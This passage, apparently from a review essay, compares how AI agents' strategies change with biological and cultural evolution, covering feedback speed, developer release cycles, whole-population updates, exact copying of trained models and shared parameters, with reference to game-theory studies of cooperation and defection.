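The amount of training needed also depends on the method, as Weis and colleagues found with the two they used, so an algorithm that needs fewer games may matter more than faster hardware.

**Feedback from the world** arrives at a pace the machine does not control. Pricing programs have to wait for customers, so the simulated periods could stretch to years or decades. An agent that plays with people has to wait for their moves. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, a round took about ten seconds, including waiting for other players. At that pace, the 80 million rounds that Weis and colleagues used for one of their methods would take about 27 years with one human partner at a time, or about a day with 10,000 partners at once.

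A widely used AI system could try a strategy with many partners at once, but some evidence can't be gathered in parallel. To find out how people respond to a strategy after a week of experience with it, the system has to keep that strategy for a week. Running a thousand trials at once would make the answer more precise, but it would still take a week. This limit particularly affects learning-aware agents.

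**Replacement by developers** matters because many language models do not update their parameters during use, but only when the developer trains, tests and releases a new version. Suppose this happens every four months. The people who deal with the model could learn its habits in a week, as the online players learned each other's, and exploit them until the next release. By this measure, the model changes more slowly than the people do, as a host evolves more slowly than its symbionts.

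By another measure, an AI agent may change faster than its human partners, since it can adapt within a conversation and its owner can rewrite its instructions in minutes. Their relative evolutionary rate therefore depends on whether the strategy in question lies in the agent's parameters, its instructions or the record of the current game.

Replacing models more often would speed up strategy change, but it could also favour selfish learners, as in the simulations of McAvoy and colleagues.

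### Where the comparison with biology fails

A successful mutant has to spread by reproduction. The ratio of the rare *Pseudomonas* cheaters to the rest of the population doubled every five hours. At that rate, one mutant among a billion cells would need 30 doublings, or about six days, to reach half the population. In practice it would take longer, because cheaters lose their advantage as they become common. By contrast, a developer can give a new model to every user at once.

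When a developer updates every agent at once, the new strategy is never rare. A lone cooperator can't spread among defectors in the one-shot donation game, but if an update turned every player into a cooperator overnight, they would all gain. An update could also turn a population of cooperators into defectors before anyone had time to retaliate. Evolutionary stability protects a strategy only against rare rivals, so it doesn't stop a developer from replacing that strategy everywhere.

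A new model can replace an old one without earning more in the game. Its developer may prefer it because it writes better code or costs less to run. Its behaviour towards other agents then spreads as a side effect, much as a gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one.

Organisms and AI models also differ in what they inherit. A yeast cell passes on its genes, including any new mutations, but an animal's offspring don't inherit what it learned. When a developer copies a trained model, the copy includes everything that training stored in the parameters. In Tanabe and Masuda's simulations, players needed hundreds of thousands of generations to turn a learned habit into an inborn one, while copying a model passes on a learned habit in one step. A model loses what it learned within a conversation unless someone saves the record or trains the model on it.

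Human culture is the closer parallel to AI agents. According to Perreault, it should change faster than genes do because people improve a technique before they pass it on and can learn from contemporaries as well as parents. Both are also true of AI agents. But people copy imperfectly and often resist change. Perreault mentions Japanese swords, which craftsmen made in essentially the same steps for almost 700 years, and the punishment of people who break social norms. A copy of a model is exact, and models have no customs that could slow their replacement, although their users may object.

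Exact inheritance can also preserve a bad starting point. McAvoy and colleagues simulated pairs of selfish learners that began with mutual defection, and none escaped it at any ratio of benefit to cost. A developer who builds each model on the last one could keep returning learners to mutual defection.

Designers can write a forgiving strategy directly, whereas the yeast cooperators depended on a lucky mutation. Large, deliberate changes like this fit poorly with much of the theory. *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory* (2023) notes that a lot of research assumes new strategies appear rarely, so that one strategy dominates the population most of the time.

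Many AI agents may share one set of parameters, and this is their hardest feature to match with anything in biology. If a thousand agents run on the same model, an update to its parameters changes all of them. Because their parameters are identical, selection among the agents can act only on what still differs, such as the instructions their owners write. Members of a bacterial clone also share their genes, but a mutation in one cell doesn't change the others.

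Sharing a Q-table can remove an obstacle to cooperation. The separate Q-learners studied by den Boer and colleagues often stayed at low prices because they could reach high prices only by switching together. In the proof by Bertrand and colleagues, two players share one table, so their preferences always change together.

Agents that share parameters can still learn to defect. In a one-shot donation game, if the training rule credits each agent only with its own reward and treats the other's move as fixed, each update makes every copy more likely to defect.
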